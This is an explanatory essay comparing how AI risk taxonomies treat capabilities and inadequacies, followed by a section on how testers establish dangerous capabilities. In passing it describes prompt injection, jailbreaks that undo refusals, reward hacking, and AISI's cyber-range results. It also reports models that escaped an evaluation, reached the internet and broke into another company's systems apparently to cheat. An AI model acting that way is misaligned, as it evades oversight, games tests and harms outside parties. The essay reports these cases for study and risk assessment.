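# AI capabilities and AI inadequacies in taxonomies of AI risk

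## What capability and inadequacy mean in a risk taxonomy

A taxonomy of AI risk sorts the ways artificial intelligence can lead to harm. Companies, regulators and safety engineers use such taxonomies as checklists so that they are less likely to overlook a danger when they assess a new system. A taxonomy can sort by who causes the harm, what kind of harm it is, when the trouble starts, or which technical property makes a system dangerous. That property can be a capability, meaning that the system can do something nobody should use it to do, or an inadequacy, meaning that it fails at its intended job.

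*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), written for the AI Standards Lab, illustrates the distinction between capabilities and inadequacies with three examples. An AI system might be able to develop novel bioweapons, which is a capability. A self-driving car might cause an accident because it cannot recognise certain objects, which is an inadequacy. A system might also generate falsehoods, which fits both categories because one could describe it as a capability to write fiction or an inadequacy at producing the truth.

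### The basic terms

Gipiškis and colleagues take their vocabulary from risk management standards and the EU's AI Act. Harm is a negative event or social development that causes damage or loss to people, property or the environment. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk source is anything that, alone or in combination, can create risk. In the car example, the harm is the pedestrian's injury, the risk is the probability of such an injury combined with its severity, and a risk source is the software's inability to detect certain objects.

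Risk sources come before harms in the causal chain, and they need not be technical. A driver who stops watching the road is a risk source, and so is a safety measure that does not work. AI capabilities and inadequacies are both risk sources. For example, a model's ability to help someone design a weapon is a risk source even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone wants it done. A language model that can find a security hole in a bank's software has that capability even if its developer only wanted a good programming assistant. An inadequacy is a technical failure in which the system does not do what it should, or does it badly, as when a dictation program makes mistakes transcribing regional accents.

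Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated use, so a program that gets the same sum right nine times out of ten has a reliability problem. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions differ from those in training. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) cites the example of a classifier that learned to tell wolves from dogs using pictures in which the wolves often stood on snow. It had learned to rely on the background, so it would probably misclassify a wolf on grass.

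A propensity is what a system tends to do in use, as distinct from what it can do, and it doesn't fit neatly under either capability or inadequacy. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. The system can find the best allocation, but its bias leads it to a worse one.

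They also put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematics. Test designers have long modelled the chance that a test-taker solves a problem as

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the problem, a is the sharpness with which success sets in, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and every gain in ability raises it. A propensity behaves differently, because a system can have too much of it as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

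P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The chance of success is now high only when the propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the factor A scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system chooses the $500 gamble, and an over-cautious one chooses the certain $10. If no amount of the propensity is too much, the upper limit drops out and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

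Neither formula depends on whether anyone wants the task done, so success at designing a toxin would follow the same rising curve as success at chess.

### Five dimensions of risk sources

Gipiškis and colleagues present their scheme as an appendix to a long catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a broad range of tasks. They keep harms in a separate taxonomy because they think earlier work mixed causes with effects. They sort risk sources along five dimensions, and capability and inadequacy are the two values of the one they call technical attributes.

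| Dimension | Values | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, partially intentional | Deliberate misuse; an accidental malfunction |
| Entity | Human, AI, a combination | A person with AI as a tool; AI acting with no human intervention |
| Failure dynamics | Isolated failure, system failure | One model producing misleading content; several sound components interacting badly |
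| Technical attributes | Capability, inadequacy | Weapon design; a missed object on the road |
| Stage of risk emergence | Before deployment, after deployment | A flaw that arises in training; a problem that appears in use |

Each risk source takes a value on every dimension, so capability does not imply malice and inadequacy does not imply accident. When a terrorist asks a model about pathogens, the terrorist supplies the intent and the model supplies the capability. But working technology can also do harm that nobody intended. Gipiškis and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief stock market collapse caused partly by interactions among trading algorithms that were each working as designed.

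The taxonomy separates inherent capabilities from extrinsic ones. An inherent capability is in the model itself, whether its developers trained for it or it emerged unplanned. Its risk grows with training data, computing power and the range of inputs and outputs (text, audio, video) that the model handles. An extrinsic capability comes from external tools such as plug-ins, and its risk grows with the power of the tools and how closely they connect to the model. For example, a model connected to laboratory equipment has capabilities that the same model lacks without that connection.

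Buda and colleagues divide inadequacies by how the system learns. In supervised and unsupervised learning, a model picks up patterns from examples, with or without labels. Its failures may come from the quality of the data, such as bias in the training data, or from the performance that training achieves. Under performance they list accuracy, reliability and robustness, with resistance to attack as a separate entry under robustness. They also mention a famous example of failure to resist attack, in which a classifier mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers altered the image too slightly for a person to notice.

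In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards. The reward signal may encourage unwanted behaviour, which Gipiškis and colleagues class as a fault of training design. They again put robustness under training performance, and under robustness they list two problems specific to reinforcement learning. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. In reward hacking, it collects the reward without doing the task.

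This is the least settled part of the scheme. Large language models typically learn first from text and then from rewards, so a single model falls under both headings. Gipiškis and colleagues say the list may be incomplete, and they warn that opaque systems can make it hard to tell which failure produced a given risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice treats propensities as a risk source alongside capabilities, but the scheme has no heading for them. It is also odd to list reward hacking as an inadequacy, since finding a loophole in a scoring rule takes some skill, but it counts as a failure because the designers wanted something else.

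### Why the boundary blurs

Gipiškis and colleagues intend the items within each dimension to be mutually exclusive and together cover every case, but they concede that the boundary between capability and inadequacy sometimes blurs. An inadequacy, unlike a capability, exists only relative to a purpose, so one behaviour can easily be both.

An image classifier that misses one traffic cone in fifty is seriously inadequate for a self-driving car but good enough for an app that sorts holiday photographs. Its capability is the same in both uses, so whether it is inadequate depends on its purpose.

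Capabilities are relative too, because a capability is always the ability to do some task, and someone has to decide what counts as success. But the task need not be one the system is meant to do. A tester can measure how well a model plans a burglary even though no one built it to help burglars. To call a poor plan an inadequacy, the tester would also have to claim that the model should have planned better.

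*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) illustrates this contrast with two ways to define an AI assistant. The capability definition covers systems that can perform administrative tasks for a user. The functional definition covers systems that ought to perform those tasks, given what their developers intended. A program built to manage appointments that loses every one is therefore a bad assistant under the functional definition, but not an assistant under the capability definition.

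### Dysfunction and misfunction

The philosophy paper *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) distinguishes two ways an artefact can malfunction, dysfunction and misfunction. An object dysfunctions when it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it occasionally fails to start the engine. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks every time. The standard depends on the type, so a cheap dart gun does not dysfunction merely because a professional one shoots straighter.

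An object misfunctions when it can do its job but also has an unwanted and avoidable effect. The examples come from product recalls. One model of film camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. One gas oven cooked properly but scorched the floor beneath it because the manufacturer had not installed an adequate heat shield.

Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how an object performs its function, not as part of the function itself. If a camera's function were to take pictures without burning anyone, every misfunction would become a dysfunction. They reject this definition because the description of the function would never end, since there is no limit to the side effects one would have to exclude. Their argument seems right for cameras and is also useful for AI, where "technical failure" can lump together systems that do their job badly and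 systems that do it well but harm people in the process.

A self-driving car that misses an object is, at least loosely, a case of dysfunction. A recommendation algorithm that holds people's attention as intended, and perhaps polarises a society in doing so, is closer to misfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that do a task well but have consequences their designers sought to avoid from systems that do it poorly, and argues that the two need separate explanations.

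Misfunction is a poor match for dangerous capability. It concerns the side effects of normal use, and someone who asks a chatbot for a bioweapon is hardly using it normally. A chatbot that complies has done what its user asked. Floridi and colleagues set aside a comparable case, arguing that a telephone used as a doorstop is not a dysfunctional doorstop, even if it holds the door badly.

Their test of avoidability is more relevant here. They did not count exhaust fumes as a misfunction of petrol cars while no comparable vehicle could run without them, and they expected that judgement to change as cleaner cars spread. By analogy, leaving the dangerous knowledge in a chatbot would look like a design fault if developers could build an equally useful one without it, and more like exhaust fumes if they could not.

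A developer's rules can also change whether a case counts as an inadequacy. Buda and colleagues give the example of Tatsuo Horiuchi, who made paintings with Excel's drawing tools. Excel's designers had not planned for this, but on the pragmatic account that Buda and colleagues favour, it was not an error, because a use is a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot's rules prohibit help with weapons, the model's knowledge of weapons is still a capability, but the chatbot fails if it shares that knowledge instead of refusing. Gipiškis and colleagues could accept both descriptions, since they count the inadequacies of safety measures among possible risk sources.

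### Whose purpose counts

Floridi and colleagues would not call even the car's software dysfunctional. A dysfunctional object does worse than others of its type, but copies of a program all behave alike unless the hardware breaks. If a programmer wants to multiply two numbers and mistakenly writes code that adds them, every copy adds correctly, and the mistake is in the design. On this view, only a type of software can misfunction, and only compared with another possible program that does the same work without the side effect.

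De Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute this claim in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, arguing that it assumes an engineer has complete control over a machine through a self-contained piece of software. Modern software is too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many other parties help create and run it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even when neither a hardware failure nor a design error is the cause.

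The older account fits machine learning even less well, because nobody specifies a trained model's function in advance. According to Buda and colleagues, the function emerges from the training data, and the model has no proper functional specification of its own. They propose judging the model together with its data and training process, and considering the intentions of designers and users. In their example, a system that classifies faces by gender is given the face of a man with feminine features. Labeling him female would be factually wrong, but labeling him male would depart from the pattern in the training examples, so either answer can count as an error, depending on the standard of comparison.

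*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 taxonomy of product failures, reviews the obvious standards for judging whether a product works and finds that none is adequate by itself. Fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. A product may meet its vendor's claims and still not solve the problem at hand. The expectations of everyone with a stake in the product are too broad a standard because they include ethical concerns that have little to do with performance.

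General-purpose models make the choice harder because they have no single purpose. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, such models can excel in complex contexts and still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Miscounting is harmless in idle conversation but becomes an inadequacy when a company uses the model to check its stock. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the previous year's edition of that report, argues that such malfunctions emerge from technical and human factors together, and that developers can foresee them even where users cannot. It would make those who build and deploy the system responsible for preventing them.

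## How published taxonomies separate the two

Gipiškis and colleagues treat capability versus inadequacy as a separate dimension. Other well-known taxonomies mostly sort AI risks by intent, by type of harm, or by both. They usually still put weapon design and a faulty car under different headings, but for reasons other than capability or inadequacy. A small change in the scenario can therefore move either one to a different heading.

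Three cases, adapted from the examples of Gipiškis and colleagues, illustrate this: a chatbot helps someone design a biological weapon, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian it did not recognise, and a chatbot states something false. In the third case, the chatbot may tell a patient the wrong dose of a drug by mistake, or it may write a lie about an election because a propagandist asked for one.

### Where the three cases land

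*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, set out an early scheme that divides risks into misuse, accidents and structure. Misuse is when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. Structural risks come from the way AI changes the situation in which people, companies and states make decisions.

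The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set of three categories for the risks of general-purpose AI: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations guided the writing of the report.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified six mechanisms by looking for recurring chains of events in more than 200 records from the AI Incident Database. This public database collects cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. The intentional mechanisms are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a working system does damage because of where it is used.

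*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and sorts them in two ways. Its Causal Taxonomy records which entity caused each risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Its Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, from discrimination to the safety of AI systems, divided into 24 subdomains.

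The 2024 Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 guide for companies that must comply with the AI Act, divides the sources of risk in a model into capabilities, propensities and affordances. An affordance is something the model's surroundings allow it to do, for example through the tools it can use.

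The three cases land as follows, with the wording or the fact that decides each placement:

| Scheme | Weapon design | Missed pedestrian | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse: a person wants to do harm | Accident: the system behaves in an unintended way | Accident if the system errs; misuse if someone orders a lie |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use: "biological and chemical risks" | Malfunction: "reliability challenges", but only if a general-purpose model drives the car | Malfunction: "fabricating information"; malicious use if someone wants to manipulate people |
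| Hoffmann | Misuse: use "against the developers' intentions" | AI failure: "errors, malfunctions, or bias"; often also a failure of human oversight | AI failure if the system errs; integration harm if a working system spreads it; misuse if someone orders it |
| Slattery and colleagues, Causal Taxonomy | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Same as the pedestrian if a mistake; same as the weapon if ordered |
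| Slattery and colleagues, Domain Taxonomy | 7.2: capabilities that raise the "potential to cause mass harm"; or 4.2: "using AI systems" to develop weapons | 7.3: systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively" | 3.1: "inadvertently"; or 4.1: "with the aim of manipulating" |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | No heading: the profile covers generative AI | Confabulation if the system errs; information integrity if the content feeds a disinformation campaign |
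| EU Code of Practice | Capability | No heading for cars; in a general-purpose model, unreliability is a propensity | Propensity: a tendency to hallucinate or produce misinformation |

Some of these placements take a little interpretation. Hoffmann gives no example of biological weapon design. Her closest examples are state-backed hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing and criminals who used it to write malware, and she counts both as misuse. The definition of 7.3 doesn't mention vehicles, but a car that fails to detect a person fits it well enough.

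### Sorting by intent

The distinction between misuse and accident depends on whether someone intended harm. The weapon designer's case is misuse because the designer wants harm, and the collision is an accident because nobody wanted it. Misuse often involves capabilities and accidents often involve inadequacies, but a person can also misuse a system by exploiting a weakness, and a capable system can do damage that nobody wanted.

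Attacks are the clearest example of an exploited weakness. Hoffmann cites experiments in which researchers used flaws in Tesla's Autopilot to make a car accelerate and veer into the oncoming lane. If an attacker used a flaw like that to hide a pedestrian from the software, the case would move from AI failures, in the unintentional half of her scheme, to attacks on AI systems, in the intentional half, even though the software's inadequacy would be unchanged.

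Bengio and colleagues meet the same difficulty with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to make an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) act against its user's wishes. They describe it in a box within their discussion of unintended reliability failures, but note that the failure is deliberate and refer readers to the pages on cyberattacks.

Bengio and colleagues' malfunctions category also covers highly capable systems. Besides reliability challenges, it includes loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. They argue that this would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The capabilities they list include long-term planning, evading oversight, and deception, which they define as behaviour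 that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The category therefore includes both a chatbot that invents a fact because it is not good enough and a system skilled enough to fool its overseers, though the two have little in common technically except that nobody wanted the result. A false statement could also fall under loss of control, since a misaligned system could deceive people without any human propagandist.

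Hoffmann's integration harm covers damage from systems that are neither failing nor under attack. An audit of Amazon found that its search engine ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones when customers searched for popular vaccine terms. The algorithms were promoting popular and relevant products, as intended. This is close to what Floridi and colleagues call misfunction. Under a scheme with only misuse and accident, it would have to be classed as an accident even though nothing broke.

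Intent can also separate cases that are technically identical. Hoffmann distinguishes misuse, where only the user wants harm, from harm by design, where the developer does too. A weapon-design model built by a hostile laboratory would fall under harm by design, while a general chatbot with the same knowledge would fall under misuse. She separates the categories because a remedy must reach a different person in each case. But she admits that outsiders often cannot tell which model a wrongdoer used, and that intention is a spectrum with negligence and recklessness in the middle. When it is unclear from the evidence whether a case is harm by design or integration harm, she assumes the harm was unintentional.

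The Causal Taxonomy in the MIT database is the clearest example of sorting risks by intent. Slattery and colleagues based it on a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, which they illustrate with a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. A human causes this danger intentionally, after deployment. Weapon design falls into the same category, while a wrong drug dose and the missed pedestrian both count as unintentional AI behaviour after deployment. These are the two most common combinations in the database, at 18% and 14% of risks respectively. The taxonomy does not record whether a system was too capable or not capable enough, so it classifies a false statement by the intent behind it.

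None of the three cases is classified under structure or systemic risk, though each could be if its earlier causes were considered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that the categories of misuse and accident direct attention to the last step before the harm. Suppose the carmaker cut its testing short because a rival was about to launch. The pedestrian's injury could then be traced to competition just as well as to the camera software. The MIT database has a subdomain for competitive dynamics (6.4), which covers races that lead companies to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

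The word "systemic" can also cause confusion because its meaning varies between sources. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society, such as effects on employment. They note that the EU's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm. Weapon design is therefore a systemic risk under the Act but a malicious-use risk in the report. Slattery and colleagues warn of this kind of confusion, giving the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model that leaks personal data from its training set or to freedom from government surveillance.

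### Sorting by technical property

Subdomains 7.2 and 7.3 of the MIT database come closest to separate headings for capability and inadequacy. Subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers systems that develop, access or receive capabilities such as deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyberattack and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves). Under its definition, mass harm may come from malicious people, a misaligned system or a system failure. The definition applies whether developers designed the capability in, it emerged in training, or the system acquired it through a tool.

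"Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that fail to fulfil their intended purpose. Slattery and colleagues describe four ways this can happen, any of which could explain the missed pedestrian. The system may lack a skill, as when the software never learned to recognise people pushing bicycles. Conditions may differ from those in training, as in a snowstorm when all the training footage was sunny. The input may be noisy, as when there is dirt on the camera, or someone may have tampered with it. Or the designers may have left a bug in the code.

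Subdomain 7.2 covers only capabilities that raise the potential for mass harm, whereas 7.3 has no such threshold. A chatbot's ability to explain how to pick a lock might help burglars, but it would not belong in 7.2. Subdomain 7.3 also covers more than poor performance. Slattery and colleagues include a hospital system that ranks patients for treatment in a way that is "technically effective but immoral", because it cannot weigh principles such as justice. One could argue that such a system does its job well but lacks a constraint on how it does it. Slattery and colleagues treat moral judgement as a capability, so they count its absence as a failure.

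False statements also show the limits of the pair. A chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong is failing to perform reliably, which 7.3 describes, but the database has a more specific category for this failure, 3.1 (false or misleading information). A system's skill at deceiving people is in 7.2. The MIT scheme therefore includes both descriptions of falsehoods that Gipiškis and colleagues found, as a capability and as an inadequacy, but places them in different domains with no cross-reference between their headings.

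Weapon design falls under two subdomains for another reason. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study in which 272 experts rated the database's 24 subdomains, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) place a harm in 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in 7.2 if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. This rule is sensible, and in effect it distinguishes an act from a property. A model's knowledge of pathogens belongs in 7.2 while it is unused, and in 4.2 when a terrorist asks for it. But Saeri and colleagues concede that the two subdomains overlap, and that an AI which helps someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

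The overlap is worse for autonomous weapons. Slattery and colleagues put them in 4.2, but acknowledge that such a weapon can also fail through a lack of capability or robustness and cause harm that neither its developers nor its operators intended. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier has much the same technical problem as the car that misses a pedestrian. The drone still usually goes under malicious actors and misuse, because Slattery and colleagues think of these weapons mainly in terms of what the people controlling them decide.

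The EU Code of Practice sorts more directly by technical property. It lists CBRN capabilities among model capabilities, so weapon design is easy to place. It has no separate heading for inadequacy, and lists both a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of performance reliability as propensities, alongside discriminatory bias and misalignment with what people intend.

The heading "propensity" fits reasonably well when a model gives the right dose nine times out of ten, since the model can evidently produce the right answer but does not do so reliably. It fits less well when the model's training data did not cover the drug. The model then lacks a capability, and the propensity is its tendency to answer anyway. The Code's list also groups models that make mistakes with models that pursue their own goals, although the two problems would need rather different fixes.

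NIST's profile avoids the problem by naming each risk separately, with no general heading for capabilities or inadequacies. "CBRN information or capabilities" covers easier access to dangerous knowledge or design abilities. "Confabulation" is a fault in the output, which is confident but false and may mislead users. "Information integrity" is mainly about how easily people can now produce content that blurs fact and fiction or serves a disinformation campaign. The profile doesn't cover the missed pedestrian because it is limited to generative AI. That case would fall under NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, which lists reliability and safety among the characteristics of trustworthy systems.

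### Causes among the effects

Gipiškis and colleagues have a more basic objection to the MIT scheme. Its Causal Taxonomy is meant to cover the origins of a risk and its Domain Taxonomy the effects, but they argue that some of the domains are themselves causal factors. Their example is domain 7, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which contains both 7.2 and 7.3. They were writing in 2024, and the version of the MIT scheme published in 2026 keeps the domain.

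The objection seems right. Possessing a dangerous capability is not an effect in the relevant sense and hurts nobody by itself, and a lack of robustness comes before the collision. Slattery and colleagues partly acknowledge this. In some places they say that the Domain Taxonomy classifies risks by their effects, and in others that it covers "hazards and harms". Gipiškis and colleagues note that some international standards use "hazard" to mean what they call a risk source, so under the second description the taxonomy is meant to include both risk sources and harms.

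Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 scheme by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas of risk from language models, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious uses. They tried to fit the risks in their database into this scheme and revised it where they could not. Risks concerning the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems were among the most common that did not fit, and these became domain 7. The frameworks they drew on mixed causes with outcomes, and they coded each risk as its source presented it, so listing only effects would have required them to rewrite much of their material.

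As a result, the Domain Taxonomy classifies the three cases by three different principles. The wrong drug dose falls under misinformation, which is a kind of effect. The weapon falls under malicious actors, a category based on who is to blame, or under dangerous capabilities, which are a property of the model. The missed pedestrian falls under lack of robustness, which is a cause. The actual harm is her injury, but there is no obvious alternative category for it because none of the seven domains covers people injured in accidents.

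Because 7.2 and 7.3 are listed among the effects, readers can't make a table of causes against effects and count the harms in each cell. That would be the natural way to find out which harms come from capabilities and which from inadequacies. One could fix this by moving 7.2 and 7.3 into the Causal Taxonomy as a fourth category, alongside entity, intent and timing, and adding a domain for physical injury. The wrong dose and the missed pedestrian would then have the same cause and different effects, which is how most people would describe them.

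Gipiškis and colleagues offer a separate taxonomy of harms in which they try to leave causes out. It distinguishes harms that result directly from AI outputs or actions from indirect ones, such as the environmental cost of manufacturing chips. The direct harms fall into four groups:

- system and operational harms, which would include the missed pedestrian, under physical systems such as transport
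- content safety harms, which include dangerous content on CBRN weapons
- societal harms, such as misinformation and fraud
- legal and rights-related harms, such as discrimination

This list groups harms from AI capabilities with harms from AI inadequacies, as a list of effects should. A lie that a propagandist used AI to generate and a chatbot's mistake both count as societal harms if they mislead the public.

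Even this list includes some risk sources among the harms. Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as damage or loss, and instructions for making a pathogen are not yet either. "Dangerous content" is a risk source by their own definition, and so are the autonomous weapons they list among operational harms. They adopted most of these categories from earlier work, including NIST's profile, and may have inherited the problem. It may also be hard to avoid, because for a harm as rare and extreme as a biological attack, the dangerous text is the part a developer can observe, so lists tend to name the text rather than the attack.

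Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious best way to organise risk sources, and that it matters more for a list to be complete than well organised. The MIT database does well by that standard. Slattery and colleagues found that earlier frameworks covered on average only eight of its 24 subdomains, so someone using only one of those frameworks would probably have missed many risks.

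### One label or several

Slattery and colleagues say that their domains are not mutually exclusive and that many risks span more than one. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be relevant to both misinformation and malicious actors. But they also say that, when coding the database, they put each risk that was relevant to several domains into the single most relevant one, and they again use AI-generated disinformation as the example. Under that rule, a bioweapon case that belongs in both 4.2 and 7.2 would be recorded in only one of them.

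Saeri and colleagues later repeated this account, writing that the Repository's coders chose one domain for each risk "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive". The phrase is puzzling, because assigning one domain per risk would make sense if the domains were exclusive. Domains can still overlap in their definitions when each risk is assigned only one, so the account is not outright contradictory, but the overlap then appears only in the definitions and not in the data.

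The label also depends on how the source described the risk, because the coders followed the source's wording and tried not to infer intent. A bioweapon scenario from a paper on dangerous capabilities would probably go to 7.2, and much the same scenario from a paper on terrorism to 4.2. The database would then put what may be a single danger in two categories because the papers described it differently.

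In the Causal Taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues put a risk that fits more than one value into a category called "Other", together with risks that were described unclearly in their sources. When risks are classified by intent, 30% fall into this category. It is not very informative, but it shows how often risks had no clear classification. The Domain Taxonomy has no such category, so readers can't tell which classifications were close calls.

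Hoffmann allows one incident to count under several mechanisms, since they can operate at the same time. She treats collisions involving driver-assistance technology as AI failures, because the technology made a mistake, and also as failures of human oversight, because the driver was supposed to be watching. US road safety investigators found many cases in which Autopilot had handed control back less than one second before impact. A coder limited to one label would have to decide whether the car or the driver was the real problem, when it may have been the handover between them.

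As a result, her totals no longer add up to the number of incidents, which makes it harder to say what share of harm each mechanism accounts for. The dimensions that Gipiškis and colleagues propose are a compromise, because they allow both misuse and capability to apply to the weapon. They do not help with false statements, where the choice is between capability and inadequacy.

How much this matters depends on how the list is used. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and an engineer who works through the whole list will find bioweapons somewhere in it. But a researcher might count the entries in 7.2 to measure how much attention the literature gives to dangerous capabilities. That count would miss every entry on weapons that a coder put in 4.2, and probably some on deceptive systems in 7.1, the subdomain for AI that pursues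 its own goals.

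## How testers establish a dangerous capability such as weapon design

To classify a system under a heading such as "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", testers have to show that it can do something dangerous, such as design a weapon. One well-documented success may be enough. A failure is much weaker evidence that the system lacks the capability, because the testers may have written a poor prompt, stopped the system too early or left out a tool that a real attacker would have. Failure is good evidence of inability only after thorough elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the system's best performance.

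### Three successes in ten attempts

Cyberattacks are easier to test than weapons, because testers can build a practice network and let a model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls these networks cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

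An assistant that finished three jobs in ten would be a nuisance in most offices, but an attacker can simply try again. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so

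P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. Each extra attempt raises this chance but lowers the chance that every attempt succeeds.

The 97% is uncertain, partly because ten attempts are a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time. Attempts on a real network may also not be independent, because a defender who notices the first break-in may repair the flaw behind it, and an attacker may learn from a failure.

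Failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and 299 for a model that succeeds one time in a hundred. Repeating the test also doesn't help if the setup is at fault, since a model that lacks the right tool may fail every time.

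AISI's test range had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack started from inside the network. AISI therefore concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it had access, and that its performance against strong defences was still unknown. "At least" is accurate because success in a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do.

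Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems it had to pass through first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The failure in April may have accurately reflected the older checkpoint's ability, but both checkpoints had the same name, and anyone who had planned their defences around that failure would have had to revise them in May.

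*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a successful AI cyberattack outside a test range. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had found a way onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. These were different models from the one AISI tested. The incident leaves little doubt that AI systems can attack a real company, but it alone does not show how these models would fare against a well-prepared defender.

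### What trying means for a model

A chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens has not failed at anything, because it never tried. Testers can handle such cases with the conditional analysis, which philosophers have applied to human abilities since the early twentieth century. On this analysis, a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. Similarly, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed at X whenever it tried. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and the settings that control how it picks its words.

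This account explains why safety training can change a model's behaviour so much without removing its capabilities. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful tasks makes it less likely to attempt them. But if someone finds a prompt that gets past the training (a jailbreak), the chatbot may perform those tasks as well as before. A small amount of further training can also undo the refusals, which would be surprising if safety training had removed the knowledge.

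The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that picked words at random would eventually print working malware, but nobody would call it a capable hacker. A single success is therefore convincing only if it is unlikely to be luck. An attack that needs 32 steps in the right order is very unlikely to succeed by luck, while a right answer on a multiple-choice test could more easily be a guess. How much reliability is enough depends on the harm, and if the harm is serious, a tester may worry about a model that succeeds only occasionally.

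It is hard to define what counts as trying for a language model. A swimmer can tell us what she meant to do, but there is no agreement that a language model means to do anything. Under the conditional analysis, whether a model is trying to do a task depends on what best explains its output, which avoids this problem. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer "Paris" to every question and then asks for the capital of France. The chatbot answers correctly, but it would also say "Paris" if the user asked about Italy. It is following an instruction rather than recalling capitals, so its correct answer is no evidence that it knows them.

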